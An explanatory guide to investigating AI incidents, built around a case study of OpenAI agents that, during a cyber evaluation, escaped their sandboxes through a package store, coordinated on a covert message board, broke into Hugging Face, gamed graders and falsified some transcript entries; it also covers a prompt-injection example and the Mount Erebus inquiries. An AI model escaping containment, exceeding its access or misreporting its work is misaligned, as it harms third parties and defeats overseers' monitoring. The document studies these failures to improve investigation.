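# How to investigate serious AI incidents when several inquiries disagree

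## What counts as a serious AI incident, and who inquires into one

A serious AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to major harm, or to a major breach of the limits its developers set for it. A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but did little or no harm. After either, the company that built the system usually investigates, and outside researchers, regulators, police and parliaments may do the same. Each of these efforts is an inquiry, an organised attempt to establish what happened and why. Inquiries work from different evidence and for different purposes, so they can report different causes for the same event. A company board may then have to use the findings to decide whether to switch a model back on, or a minister to decide whether to change the law.

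### Where the threshold lies

Much of the official vocabulary comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event that has led, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The incident is serious if someone dies or suffers serious harm to health, if the disruption of infrastructure is both serious and irreversible, or if the breach or damage is serious. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm, including a near miss, is an "AI hazard".

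Suppose a clinic answers its email with an AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as a browser or a mail account. A message arrives with instructions hidden in its text, and the agent follows them and forwards patient records to a stranger. If the records contain only one patient's address, this is an AI incident. If they are the psychiatric files of every patient, it is a serious incident. If a mail filter blocks the outgoing message, it is only a hazard. Near misses like this are worth investigating carefully because the agent did the same thing in all three cases.

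Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide how severe an incident must be to count as serious, and the laws differ. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues compare them in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). The EU AI Act, like the OECD, counts an incident as serious only if it has caused harm. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, also counts one kind of event that need not hurt anyone, in which a model materially raises the risk of catastrophe by deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this. New York has adopted California's definition. A model that breaks out of its test environment without causing harm can therefore fall below the European threshold, although an engineer trying to prevent the next breakout would learn as much from it as from a harmful one.

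Readers from transport safety may know the word "incident" in a different sense. The *Investigation report terminology* of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) uses "accident" for an event with adverse consequences and "incident" for one that only had the potential for them. An aviation incident is therefore often what people in AI would call a near miss.

### Who inquires, and with what powers

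| Inquiry | Purpose | Powers | Usual standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company review | Find what failed and repair it | Full access to its own systems and staff | None fixed |
| Invited outside evaluator | Give an independent answer to agreed questions | Whatever access the company grants | None fixed |
| Permanent safety board | Prevent recurrence | Powers under statute to secure and examine evidence | At the ATSB, "probable", meaning 66% or more |
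| Regulator | Enforce the rules and limit further harm | Demand reports, order corrective measures | Depends on the statute |
| Criminal investigation | Establish whether someone committed an offence | Search, seizure, arrest | Beyond reasonable doubt, at trial |
| Legislative or judge-led commission | Establish facts in public and recommend changes | Often can compel documents and witnesses | Usually the balance of probabilities for judges; legislatures rarely fix one |

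The company review nearly always comes first, because the company has the logs. Sometimes the law requires this review. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, obliges the provider of a high-risk system to investigate a serious incident without delay and to cooperate with the authorities. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Act does not specifically require providers of AI systems to report the result of that investigation. The main obligations for one large group of high-risk systems now start only on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

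A company can invite an outside evaluator to examine an incident, but the evaluator works on the company's terms. OpenAI asked METR, an independent research organisation that tests AI models, to examine the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in a hacking incident in July 2026. The two agreed on seven questions in advance, and OpenAI kept the right to redact non-public information. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who wrote the resulting *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis. They could ask for more data and got it on several occasions, but they could not compel OpenAI to provide anything.

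Aviation offers the model of a permanent safety board. *Annex 13* (2024), the accident investigation rules of the United Nations aviation agency ICAO, makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and excludes assigning blame or liability. The ATSB's *Purpose of safety investigations* likewise rules out investigating for the purpose of regulatory or criminal action. The investigating authority must also be independent of the state's aviation authorities, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary on the website of the pilots' federation IFALPA. *Beyond Training* (2026) takes up a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to apply this arrangement to AI. It explains that when operator, regulator and investigator are not separate, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. This is an argument by analogy, and the paper acknowledges that no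 older regime provides a complete template for AI.

A regulator has a wider brief. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* lists early detection of risk, accountability, quick action and public trust as the aims of serious incident reports. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Commission's AI Office will receive some of these reports and now has sole supervision of AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. A regulator can act quickly on what it learns, but it also has a stake in the outcome because an inquiry may find that its own rules or supervision fell short.

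Criminal investigators try to establish what people and companies did, in what state of mind, and whether it was an offence. They have the strongest powers of any investigators, but witnesses also have the most reason to say little to them. A judge-led commission under Britain's *Inquiries Act 2005* investigates the facts and recommends changes in order to restore confidence. It cannot determine civil or criminal liability, even if the public wants it to. It can compel evidence, though according to the Act's *Explanatory Notes*, most people are expected to comply with an informal request.

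Two inquiries can weigh the evidence identically and still appear to disagree because they use different standards of proof, shown in the last column of the table. A standard of proof is how sure an inquiry must be before it states a finding. "Balance of probabilities", the ordinary civil standard, means "more likely than not", as a coroner told a jury in a case on the National Archives website. The ATSB requires more certainty than that, but less than the criminal standard. Suppose investigators are 55% sure that a skipped safety check contributed to an incident. A civil court could find that it did. The ATSB could not list the skipped check as a contributing factor, but could still report it as an "other factor that increased risk". The ATSB warns that this label does not mean the factor played no part.

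### Direct, contributing and organisational causes

The direct cause is the last step before the harm. In the clinic's case, the agent treated text in an email as an instruction and sent the files. A contributing factor is a condition that made the harm more likely or worse but could not have caused it alone. For example, the software around the model might not have screened incoming messages, and the agent might have had access to every patient's file when it needed only the appointment book. An organisational cause lies further back, in how the people responsible ran things. Perhaps nobody at the vendor had the job of reviewing what the agent could access.

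*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses a leak of this kind and sorts its causes into three categories: the system's design and training, the context it worked in, and the agent's own errors of understanding and decision. The errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they arise from the design and the context. Each category needs a different repair by a different party. For example, a vendor can clean the inputs, and whoever runs the agent can keep it away from websites known to carry malicious text. The parties to an incident therefore have an interest in which cause the report lists first.

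A safety investigation can trace causes further back than an inquiry into responsibility generally can. The ATSB calls something a contributing factor if, without it, the event would probably not have happened, or would have done less harm, or another contributing factor would probably not have existed. The last condition lets investigators work backwards one link at a time. The bureau's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* contrasts this with inquiries into responsibility, which generally measure each factor against the event itself. If three links in a chain each have a 70% chance of being real, and the links are independent, the whole chain has a chance of about 34%. A safety board could therefore accept every link and name the organisational cause at the start of the chain, while a court would find that this cause probably did not produce the accident.

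### How reward shapes an AI agent

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it continues any text it is given. Developers first adjust the weights using a huge body of writing. To make an agent, they then typically use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and a grader, usually automatic, scores the attempt. The training software then adjusts the weights so that the kinds of steps that led to a high score become more likely. Repeating this on a vast scale produces considerable skill, but nobody writes the agent's habits down as rules, and the agent can learn a habit that nobody wanted because it scored well.

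During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. An investigator who can run earlier and later checkpoints can compare them to find out roughly when a behaviour appeared. Weights, checkpoints, training data, training records and the model's internal activity together make up the model internals, which users don't see. Each run of an agent also leaves a transcript, the record of its actions. If the developer has kept it, the transcript includes the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it acts or answers. These records can be enormous. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and had to use other AI agents to read most of them.

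Reward hacking is getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend. OpenAI gave a clear example in its technical report on the July incident, in which its agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The example comes from training, where an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send test inputs to a hidden copy and check whether the outputs matched. The agent found a flaw that let it write files to where the hidden copy was stored, used this to get the program, and submitted it as its own work. The grader rewarded the answer, and training reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI found that this sort of cheating had increased over the training runs behind the incident. Reward hacking is harder to define than this example suggests, because developers want agents to find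 legitimate shortcuts.

### How this differs from a crashed aircraft

AI incident investigators have an advantage over air accident investigators because they can copy the system exactly and rerun it as often as the budget allows, changing one condition each time. But they can do this only if they have access to the model. Wijk and colleagues could not query the model chiefly involved in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

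Rerunning an agent may not reproduce what it did during an incident. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes repeated tests of an agent called OpenClaw under fixed conditions. When asked to set a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a notes file. Its reasoning and choice of tools varied between runs, although configuration files and folder layouts stayed the same. The paper attributes such differences to randomness in the model's choice of words, small changes in the input assembled for it, and outside services that return different results at different times. A single rerun in which a behaviour doesn't appear therefore proves very little. A behaviour that occurs in one run in a hundred has more than a one-in-three chance of not appearing in 100 reruns, and it takes about 300 reruns to bring that chance below 5%.

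Custody of the evidence also differs. The state where an aircraft crashes must protect the wreckage, but after an AI incident nearly everything an investigator needs is on the servers of the company whose conduct is in question. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine a financial adviser's AI agent that begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's maker can check whether poisoned training data was to blame, while an outside regulator sees only the agent's outputs and must infer the cause from them, with much lower confidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun found no standard procedure for makers to disclose such evidence.

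Even investigators with complete access to the records may not be able to establish the cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation, which was that several changes that had each looked beneficial "may have played a part" in combination, even though the company had all the records.

A model's chain of thought is evidence about what drove an action, but like any witness statement, it has to be tested against other evidence. Sometimes it openly reveals misconduct. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning included a plan to cheat a test by skipping parts of it. But they also cite a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that penalising a model for reasoning about reward hacking can lead it to hide the behaviour. The text may then look innocent while the reward hacking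 continues.

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a 37-page account of the Hugging Face incident, and the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outside investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. Whoever decides what to do about the model and its safeguards has to read both reports, work out where they differ and why, and act while some of the causes are still in dispute.

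## One AI incident with several reports: OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

The Hugging Face incident began during a routine OpenAI test of how well two of its models could attack software. One was a research model that the company did not intend to release, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers already used. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks built by outside researchers. Each task names a flaw in a program, and the agent is supposed to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, closed-off computing environments with no direct internet access, and turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do without them. The agents could still install software packages from an internal store, which ran on a product called Artifactory, and they got out of the sandboxes through that store.

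### From the first notes to the disclosure

OpenAI traces the behaviour to training runs that spring. The earliest sign it found is a file that agents wrote to Artifactory on 20 April. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later another agent left a note there asking for a data file it needed for its task. Other agents found such notes on 13 May and added their own, and they soon had a working message board that nobody at OpenAI had set up. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board. At about that time an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed disallowed internet access, but OpenAI mentions no action that followed.

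Two alerts came before the intrusion. On 26 June agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory, and the next day a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the evaluation and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage. After a further alert on 5 July, responders found signs of an administrator-level takeover. OpenAI took the installation offline, replaced it with a rebuilt one on 6 July, which erased the message board, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Although responders had seen the board on 27 June, OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response were not yet aware of it or of the significance of the agents' communication.

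The agents soon had a new message board. Wijk and colleagues date its first message to about 23:00 on 8 July (all times here are UTC). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the board up to 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 9 July agents took control of a sandbox rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the web and posted them on the board.

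The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. Shortly after 04:30 on the 11th, an agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data, and soon after 16:00 agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's systems. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of servers). According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 production workers (the programs that process datasets for Hugging Face) and downloaded four private code repositories. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Hugging Face locked out the rest on the 13th.

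Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days later. The company had recognised its attacker as a system of AI agents and had reported the incident to law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was behind the agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. At noon on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, which agents had also broken into. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its own intrusion. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI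 accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

According to OpenAI's own summary, the company detected the problem on 19 July. On 20 July it learned that the behaviour had reached another company. But Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI missed several chances, going back to late May. The chronology supports this, since staff had seen parts of the same behaviour in May, June and early July. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

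### The accounts and what each covered

Three detailed reports cover the incident. Hugging Face released its technical timeline on 27 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The security specialist Bruce Schneier reprinted the timeline's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The other two reports, one by OpenAI and one by METR and Redwood Research, are dated 26 August.

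| Report | Period | Questions | Main evidence | Outside its scope or view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | How the attacker got in and what it reached | Logs recovered from the rented sandbox, matched with Hugging Face's own | Events inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI | 20 April to 20 July, with later repairs | How the agents got out, what they did, why the models behaved this way, what to change | OpenAI's own logs, transcripts and training records | OpenAI's handling of alignment incidents, which it is reviewing separately |
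| METR and Redwood Research | 26 June to 13 July, in practice from 7 July | Seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files from the board | Origins in training, safeguards, OpenAI's response, events after 13 July |

The seven questions were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark contributed. Wijk and colleagues therefore had no mandate to judge whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents sooner, and the fact that they didn't address it doesn't imply an opinion.

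All three reports overlap only on the five days from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from those days, and noze gives the daily counts, including 1,135 on 10 July and 7,677 on 11 July. These figures can't be compared with the number of messages on the board or agents involved, because Hugging Face counted the actions it could recover from the rented sandbox, while Wijk and colleagues counted the messages agents wrote to one another inside OpenAI's systems.

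The three reports also draw on each other, so agreement among them about how the agents escaped OpenAI's sandbox does not amount to three independent confirmations. Hugging Face refers to OpenAI's own blog post for the escape. Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the attack from the timelines of Hugging Face and OpenAI, and OpenAI drew partly on the work of METR and Redwood.

Several other accounts are narrower. OpenAI gave an interim account at the Black Hat security conference in early August and published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) as a companion to its technical report. JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, released its own disclosure of the product's flaws, as Willison (2026) noted in late July.

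### Where the reports conflict

OpenAI and the outside investigators agree that the research model drove the attack. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents to it and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. Both sides also agree that impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating, and that the agents put much effort into deceiving automated graders but showed little sign of trying to deceive human reviewers. The main disagreements are about three other points.

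| Point | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues | Kind of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" | Mainly "understanding the implementation of the scorer rather than stealing answer keys" | Partly wording, partly real |
| Records | No observed attempt "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see" | About 7% of transcripts contain falsified entries, all small in scale | Real, unless OpenAI means other logs or another kind of change |
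| Impossible tasks | No model has ever solved 198 of 898, or 22% | The benchmark's authors estimate that 30 to 40% are impossible | Probably definition |

### What the agents were after

Hugging Face sides with OpenAI on the agents' motive. In the summary that Schneier reprinted, it infers that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test solutions. Hugging Face had recovered the agents' commands and submissions, whereas Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' chains of thought.

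Those chains of thought show why stolen solutions would have been of limited use. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They didn't submit it because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained by a shortcut. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never put such a check in place, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag. But because the agents believed in the check, they needed to know how the scorer worked, and they hoped to find clues in records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face.

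To see how common this aim was, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, during the hour when the most agents joined. The model could give an agent more than one motive, and it labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' recorded attempts. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% and getting solutions or recorded attempts for about 30%.

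The investigators had no time to check the labels behind these numbers carefully, and they regard the two leading motives as hard to separate. A recording of an earlier attempt may contain a solution, and it may also show how the scorer treated it. The search for Hugging Face credentials seems to have started on 9 July with a dataset of this ambiguous kind, a collection of another model's attempts at a similar benchmark. The sample also comes from a single hour after the first successful break-in, so it is weak evidence of why the first agents turned to Hugging Face.

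Part of the conflict is therefore about wording. OpenAI's phrase about finding solutions can include searching for recorded attempts, and elsewhere its report describes agents trying to convince the evaluator that they had not cheated, which fits the METR and Redwood account. The reports still disagree about what most agents mainly wanted, and the outside investigators have the better evidence because they published counts and OpenAI did not. The answer affects the fix, because keeping solutions off the internet would remove much of the temptation if agents wanted solutions, but would do little if they wanted to learn about a scorer because their tasks were impossible. In that case, OpenAI would do better to remove those tasks or give agents an acceptable way to report that a task cannot be done.

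### Whether the records are intact

The second conflict matters most to later investigators, since nearly everything known about the agents' conduct comes from their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the record in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. One transcript shows a harmless command followed by a result that the command could not have produced. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests. Many agents also wanted to delete evidence of earlier cheating, but the investigators saw no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July.

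The 7% figure comes from transcripts mainly of agents that used the message board, so it is not the rate among all the tens of thousands of agents in the evaluation. It is probably too low even for agents on the board, because the automated search missed some cases that the investigators found by other means. The investigators also could not rule out more careful falsification, which would have been harder to spot.

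Two explanations could reconcile OpenAI's statement with this finding. OpenAI's graders and monitors may use a different log from the transcripts it gave to METR and Redwood. Or OpenAI may have meant only changes to existing log entries, which the outside investigators did not find either. If neither explanation is right, the statement is wrong for at least 96 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues lean against the first explanation because they guess that a scorer checking for cheating would have used transcripts like the ones they received.

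The investigators discovered the falsified entries during their third visit to OpenAI, on 15 and 16 August, and sent the company a revised draft on the 19th, a week before both reports appeared. OpenAI therefore probably knew of the finding when it published its statement, and may well have meant something narrower than a reader would assume. It could settle this by saying whether its monitors read the same record that the investigators did.

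Even if OpenAI's statement is correct, it may not hold for later events. Agents broke further into OpenAI's infrastructure between 13 and 19 July, and Wijk and colleagues had no transcripts of that break-in. They could not rule out that agents had succeeded in altering older records by then.

### How many tasks were impossible

The two reports use different measures of impossible tasks. OpenAI counted tasks for which "no model has ever produced a correct answer", over many attempts. Wijk and colleagues call a task impossible if nobody can break into the target program using the flaw the task specifies. The 30 to 40% figure they repeat from the benchmark's creators uses this second definition.

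A task that no model has solved may be possible but very hard. An impossible task can still have a correct flag recorded if an agent obtained it by a forbidden route, because OpenAI did not check how agents obtained flags. Applied to 898 tasks, the authors' estimate gives about 270 to 360 impossible ones. If that is right, models must have produced correct flags for at least 70 tasks that have no legitimate solution.

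That is plausible, because the agents could work out any flag. If every correct answer had instead come by the intended route, at most 22% of the tasks could be impossible, and the authors' estimate would be too high. OpenAI could find out by checking how its models got the answers it counts as correct. Until then, the 22% can't be treated as the share of impossible tasks. The figure is still useful, because 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this unsolved group.

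### Smaller mismatches

The reports also disagree on some details. OpenAI dates the first entry on the new message board to 16:01 on 8 July, seven hours before the first message in the METR and Redwood chronology. The difference seems to be one of definition. Wijk and colleagues describe the board's founder as making test entries for about seven hours before it wrote anything meant for other agents, so OpenAI may have timed the first test.

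The reports' counts of exposed credentials are harder to reconcile. OpenAI reports that an agent found 14 valid Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues report that it found two working ones at about that time. The agent may have tried two before it tested the others, but neither report explains the difference. The difference doesn't affect the main findings, and investigators could probably resolve it by checking the agent's transcript.

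The two companies' descriptions of the damage also differ, but they are compatible because most of what OpenAI describes belonged to Hugging Face itself, not to its customers. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed only five datasets of customer content, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. OpenAI lists stolen credentials, internal data and four code repositories.

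### What the reports leave out

None of the three reports explains why OpenAI's staff judged on 27 June that the evaluation could continue or why they approved the restart on 7 July, including what they knew and considered at the time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that OpenAI quotes essentially no reasoning from its models and none from its employees. OpenAI's separate review of how it responds to such incidents may provide this information, but the company had not finished it when the technical report came out.

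The reports also leave open whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues say this question was outside their scope, and OpenAI does not answer it. Wijk and colleagues did find that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task and that ethical doubts rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part. Another refrained from shutting down Hugging Face machines but kept using stolen credentials. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

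OpenAI is also the only source on how the behaviour developed in training and on the break-in to its own systems, up to the discovery of the break-in on 19 July. Readers can't check either against an independent account. The sudden end of so many agents on 12 July remains unexplained. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, and OpenAI does not mention it. The cause matters for judging the danger, because an attack that stopped by accident might otherwise have gone further.

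All three reports come from the two companies or from evaluators one of them invited, and none tries to settle legal responsibility. In August, Schneier asked why OpenAI was not facing charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Answering that would require evidence about what people at OpenAI knew and intended, which is where the reports offer the least.

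OpenAI has added to its account since August. Its running page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, has entries from July to September 2026. OpenAI says there that it first understood the incident mainly as a security problem. It now attributes the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not want, to solve hard tasks. It also calls the intrusion the most severe activity of this kind that it has identified from its models so far. Anyone relying on the August reports should check this page and the web edition of the METR and Redwood report for later corrections.

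## Working out why two inquiries disagree

Two inquiries can contradict each other without either having made a mistake. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI and the outside investigators gave different figures for the share of tasks that were impossible, probably because they were counting different things. Before deciding whom to believe, a reader should find out what kind of disagreement it is, because that determines how to resolve it. New evidence can settle a dispute about what happened, but not one between investigators who accept the same events and differ over which to call the cause.

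### A procedure for sorting disagreements

Investigators should take one disputed point at a time, since two reports may differ for one reason on the timeline and for another on the cause. For each point, they should copy out each inquiry's exact finding and the evidence for it, then work down this table from the top. More than one row may apply.

| Source of the disagreement | How to recognise it | What would remove it |
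|---|---|---|
| Period or scope | The inquiries covered different dates or questions, or used one word for two things | Restate both findings for the same period, question and definition |
| Standard of proof | One inquiry writes "cannot be ruled out", the other "most likely" | Ask how probable each thinks the claim is, or apply one standard to both |
| Facts | Two findings about one event cannot both be true, or one inquiry had evidence the other lacked | Share the evidence or obtain the missing record |
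| Purpose | The inquiries had different tasks, such as assigning blame and preventing recurrence | Usually nothing; read each finding as an answer to its own question |
| Stop rule | Both accept the same chain of events but name different links as the cause | Set out the whole chain and ask each inquiry why it stopped where it did |
| Method | Both had the same evidence and question but analysed the evidence differently | Have each team run the other's analysis |
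| Interest | The finding suits whoever ran or commissioned the inquiry, and it outruns the evidence or omits some | Have someone without a stake redo that part of the work |

The checks on scope and standard of proof come first because they require only the two reports and often show that the inquiries don't contradict each other. The check for conflicts of interest comes last because almost every inquiry has a sponsor with something to lose, so a critic can always allege bias. A stake in the answer is a good reason to check the work, but it doesn't show that the finding is wrong.

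Suppose the vendor of the clinic's email agent and a privacy regulator both report on the leaked patient files. If the vendor counts 3 files and the regulator counts 300, they disagree about a fact, and checking the mail server's log should settle it. If the vendor "found no evidence" that anyone opened the files and the regulator "cannot exclude" it, both statements can be true. If the vendor blames the malicious email and the regulator blames the agent's access to every patient's file, they probably agree on the sequence of events but stopped tracing the causes at different points.

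### Why investigators stop where they do

Every cause has causes of its own, so an investigator has to stop somewhere. A stop rule is the point, often unstated, at which the investigator stops looking for earlier causes. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued in *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990) that nothing in the events themselves determines this point. Analysts tend to stop when the evidence runs out, or when they reach a cause that looks familiar or that they know how to fix.

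How far back investigators trace the causes also depends on their aim. According to Rasmussen, someone who wants to assign responsibility goes back until they find a person who made an error while in control of their own actions, while someone who wants to improve the system looks for a place where a change would help, which may be much further back. Human error is a common stopping point because it is a familiar explanation. "The model was misaligned" could become a similar stopping point in AI investigations. It may be true, but an engineer can't learn from it which part of the training produced the behaviour or why the safeguards failed to contain it.

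Some stop rules come from an investigator's instructions. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals. All eight assumed what the paper calls complex linear models, in which several causes combine along paths that lead to the accident. The paper argues that investigators find the kinds of causes their model leads them to look for, and that organisations then fix the causes they have found. It did not measure how closely investigators follow the manuals or how many causes they miss, but it suggests checking what each inquiry's template covers. If a template has no place for the regulator's conduct, a report that doesn't mention the regulator is very little evidence that the regulator acted properly.

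### Mount Erebus: one chain of events, two stopping points

On 28 November 1979, an Air New Zealand DC-10 on a sightseeing flight over Antarctica flew into Mount Erebus, killing all 257 people on board. Ron Chippindale, New Zealand's Chief Inspector of Air Accidents, investigated first. Peter Mahon, a High Court judge, then held a public inquiry as a one-man Royal Commission.

For 14 months the airline's computerised flight plan had routed flights over the flat sea ice of McMurdo Sound, well to the west of Mount Erebus. About six hours before departure, airline staff changed the coordinates of the last leg, which now led straight to the mountain, and nobody told the crew. Captain Jim Collins descended below the cloud to 1,500 feet, where the white slope ahead blended into the white overcast, an illusion known as whiteout.

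Chippindale knew the coordinates had been changed, and erebus.co.nz's *Chippindale Report*, a critical account on a website of the pilots' association, acknowledges that he recorded the airline's failure to tell the crew. He still gave the probable cause as the captain's decision to continue at low level towards an area where the surface and horizon were hard to make out, when the crew was not certain of its position. In June 1980 he told reporters that he took the probable cause to be "the last thing that made the accident inevitable", according to PA's *No ‘definite’ cause found for DC10 Erebus crash*. This rule will often place the probable cause in the cockpit, because the crew are usually the last people who could have prevented a crash.

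In the New Zealand Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission to Inquire into the Crash* (1981), Mahon listed ten factors, including the captain's decision to descend and the whiteout, and held that the disaster would not have happened if any one of them had been absent. He chose the airline's failure to tell the crew that it had changed their route as the "dominant cause" because that mistake had operated from before take-off until the impact. He attributed the mistake to the airline's incompetent administrative procedures. If Mahon had applied Chippindale's rule to the ten factors, he would have had to choose one near the end of the flight.

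Mahon's rule was less decisive than he made it sound. Another of his ten factors was that nobody had given Collins a topographical map showing the computer's route, and the crew also lacked that map for the whole flight.

Much of the disagreement between the two inquiries comes from their different purposes. The airline's lawyers asked Mahon only to list the contributing causes. He agreed that this would be "fully adequate" for preventing accidents, but his terms of reference also required him to say whether anyone's blameworthy act or omission had contributed. He found that only two of the ten factors involved blame, the missing map and the failure to tell the crew about the change.

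Mahon also limited how far he traced the causes. He cleared the airline's board because he thought no director could be expected to look into the daily running of flight operations. He criticised the regulator, the Civil Aviation Division, for not checking that captains had flown the Antarctic route before under supervision. He thought such a flight would very probably have prevented the disaster, but the lack of one is not among his ten factors, so a reader who relied only on that list would miss a cause he considered important.

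The two men also disagreed about facts. NZHistory's *The Inquiry and Mahon's report* records that Chippindale was the first of 52 witnesses at the public hearings, so Mahon had much evidence that came out after Chippindale had finished. PA's *Judge tried to clear pilots* reported in February 1982 that Chippindale's reply listed 66 points of disagreement. Chippindale disputed which words were audible on the cockpit recording, and he doubted that Captain Collins had plotted the route at home the night before. Mahon relied on that plotting to show that Collins was sure of his position, though wrong.

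Chippindale and Mahon also disagreed about the standard of conduct expected of the crew. Chippindale accepted that the briefing errors were serious, but held that the crew should have used their instruments to check their position before descending. Mahon found that the crew had made no error that contributed to the accident. The stop rules explain why the two reports name different causes, but they don't explain Mahon's finding, which depends on the disputed facts and on what can reasonably be expected of a pilot.

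### What the Privy Council did and did not overturn

Mahon's findings went beyond the causes of the crash. He accused the airline's witnesses of "an orchestrated litany of lies" and ordered Air New Zealand to pay $150,000 towards the cost of the inquiry. The airline went to the Court of Appeal, which quashed the costs order in 1981. Mahon appealed to the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, which dismissed his appeal on 20 October 1983.

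NZPA's *Privy Council dismisses Mahon appeal*, which quotes the judgment at length, makes it possible to separate what fell from what stood:

- The judges held that Mahon was not entitled to find a "pre-determined plan of deception", or to order the airline to pay costs as a punishment for it.
- They rejected two findings of fact behind that accusation. Mahon had found that the airline adopted the McMurdo Sound route on purpose and then concealed this, and that its management planned to destroy incriminating documents.
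- They accepted that he was entitled to disbelieve several executive pilots who denied knowing about earlier low flights. They did not accept that these pilots had lied as part of a common plan.
- They did not review his findings on the cause of the crash, which the airline had not challenged.

The grounds were procedural as well as factual. erebus.co.nz's *Privy Council Judgement* explains that natural justice required Mahon to base a finding on evidence that tended to prove it, and to hear relevant evidence on the other side. These requirements matter to any inquiry that might accuse a witness of lying.

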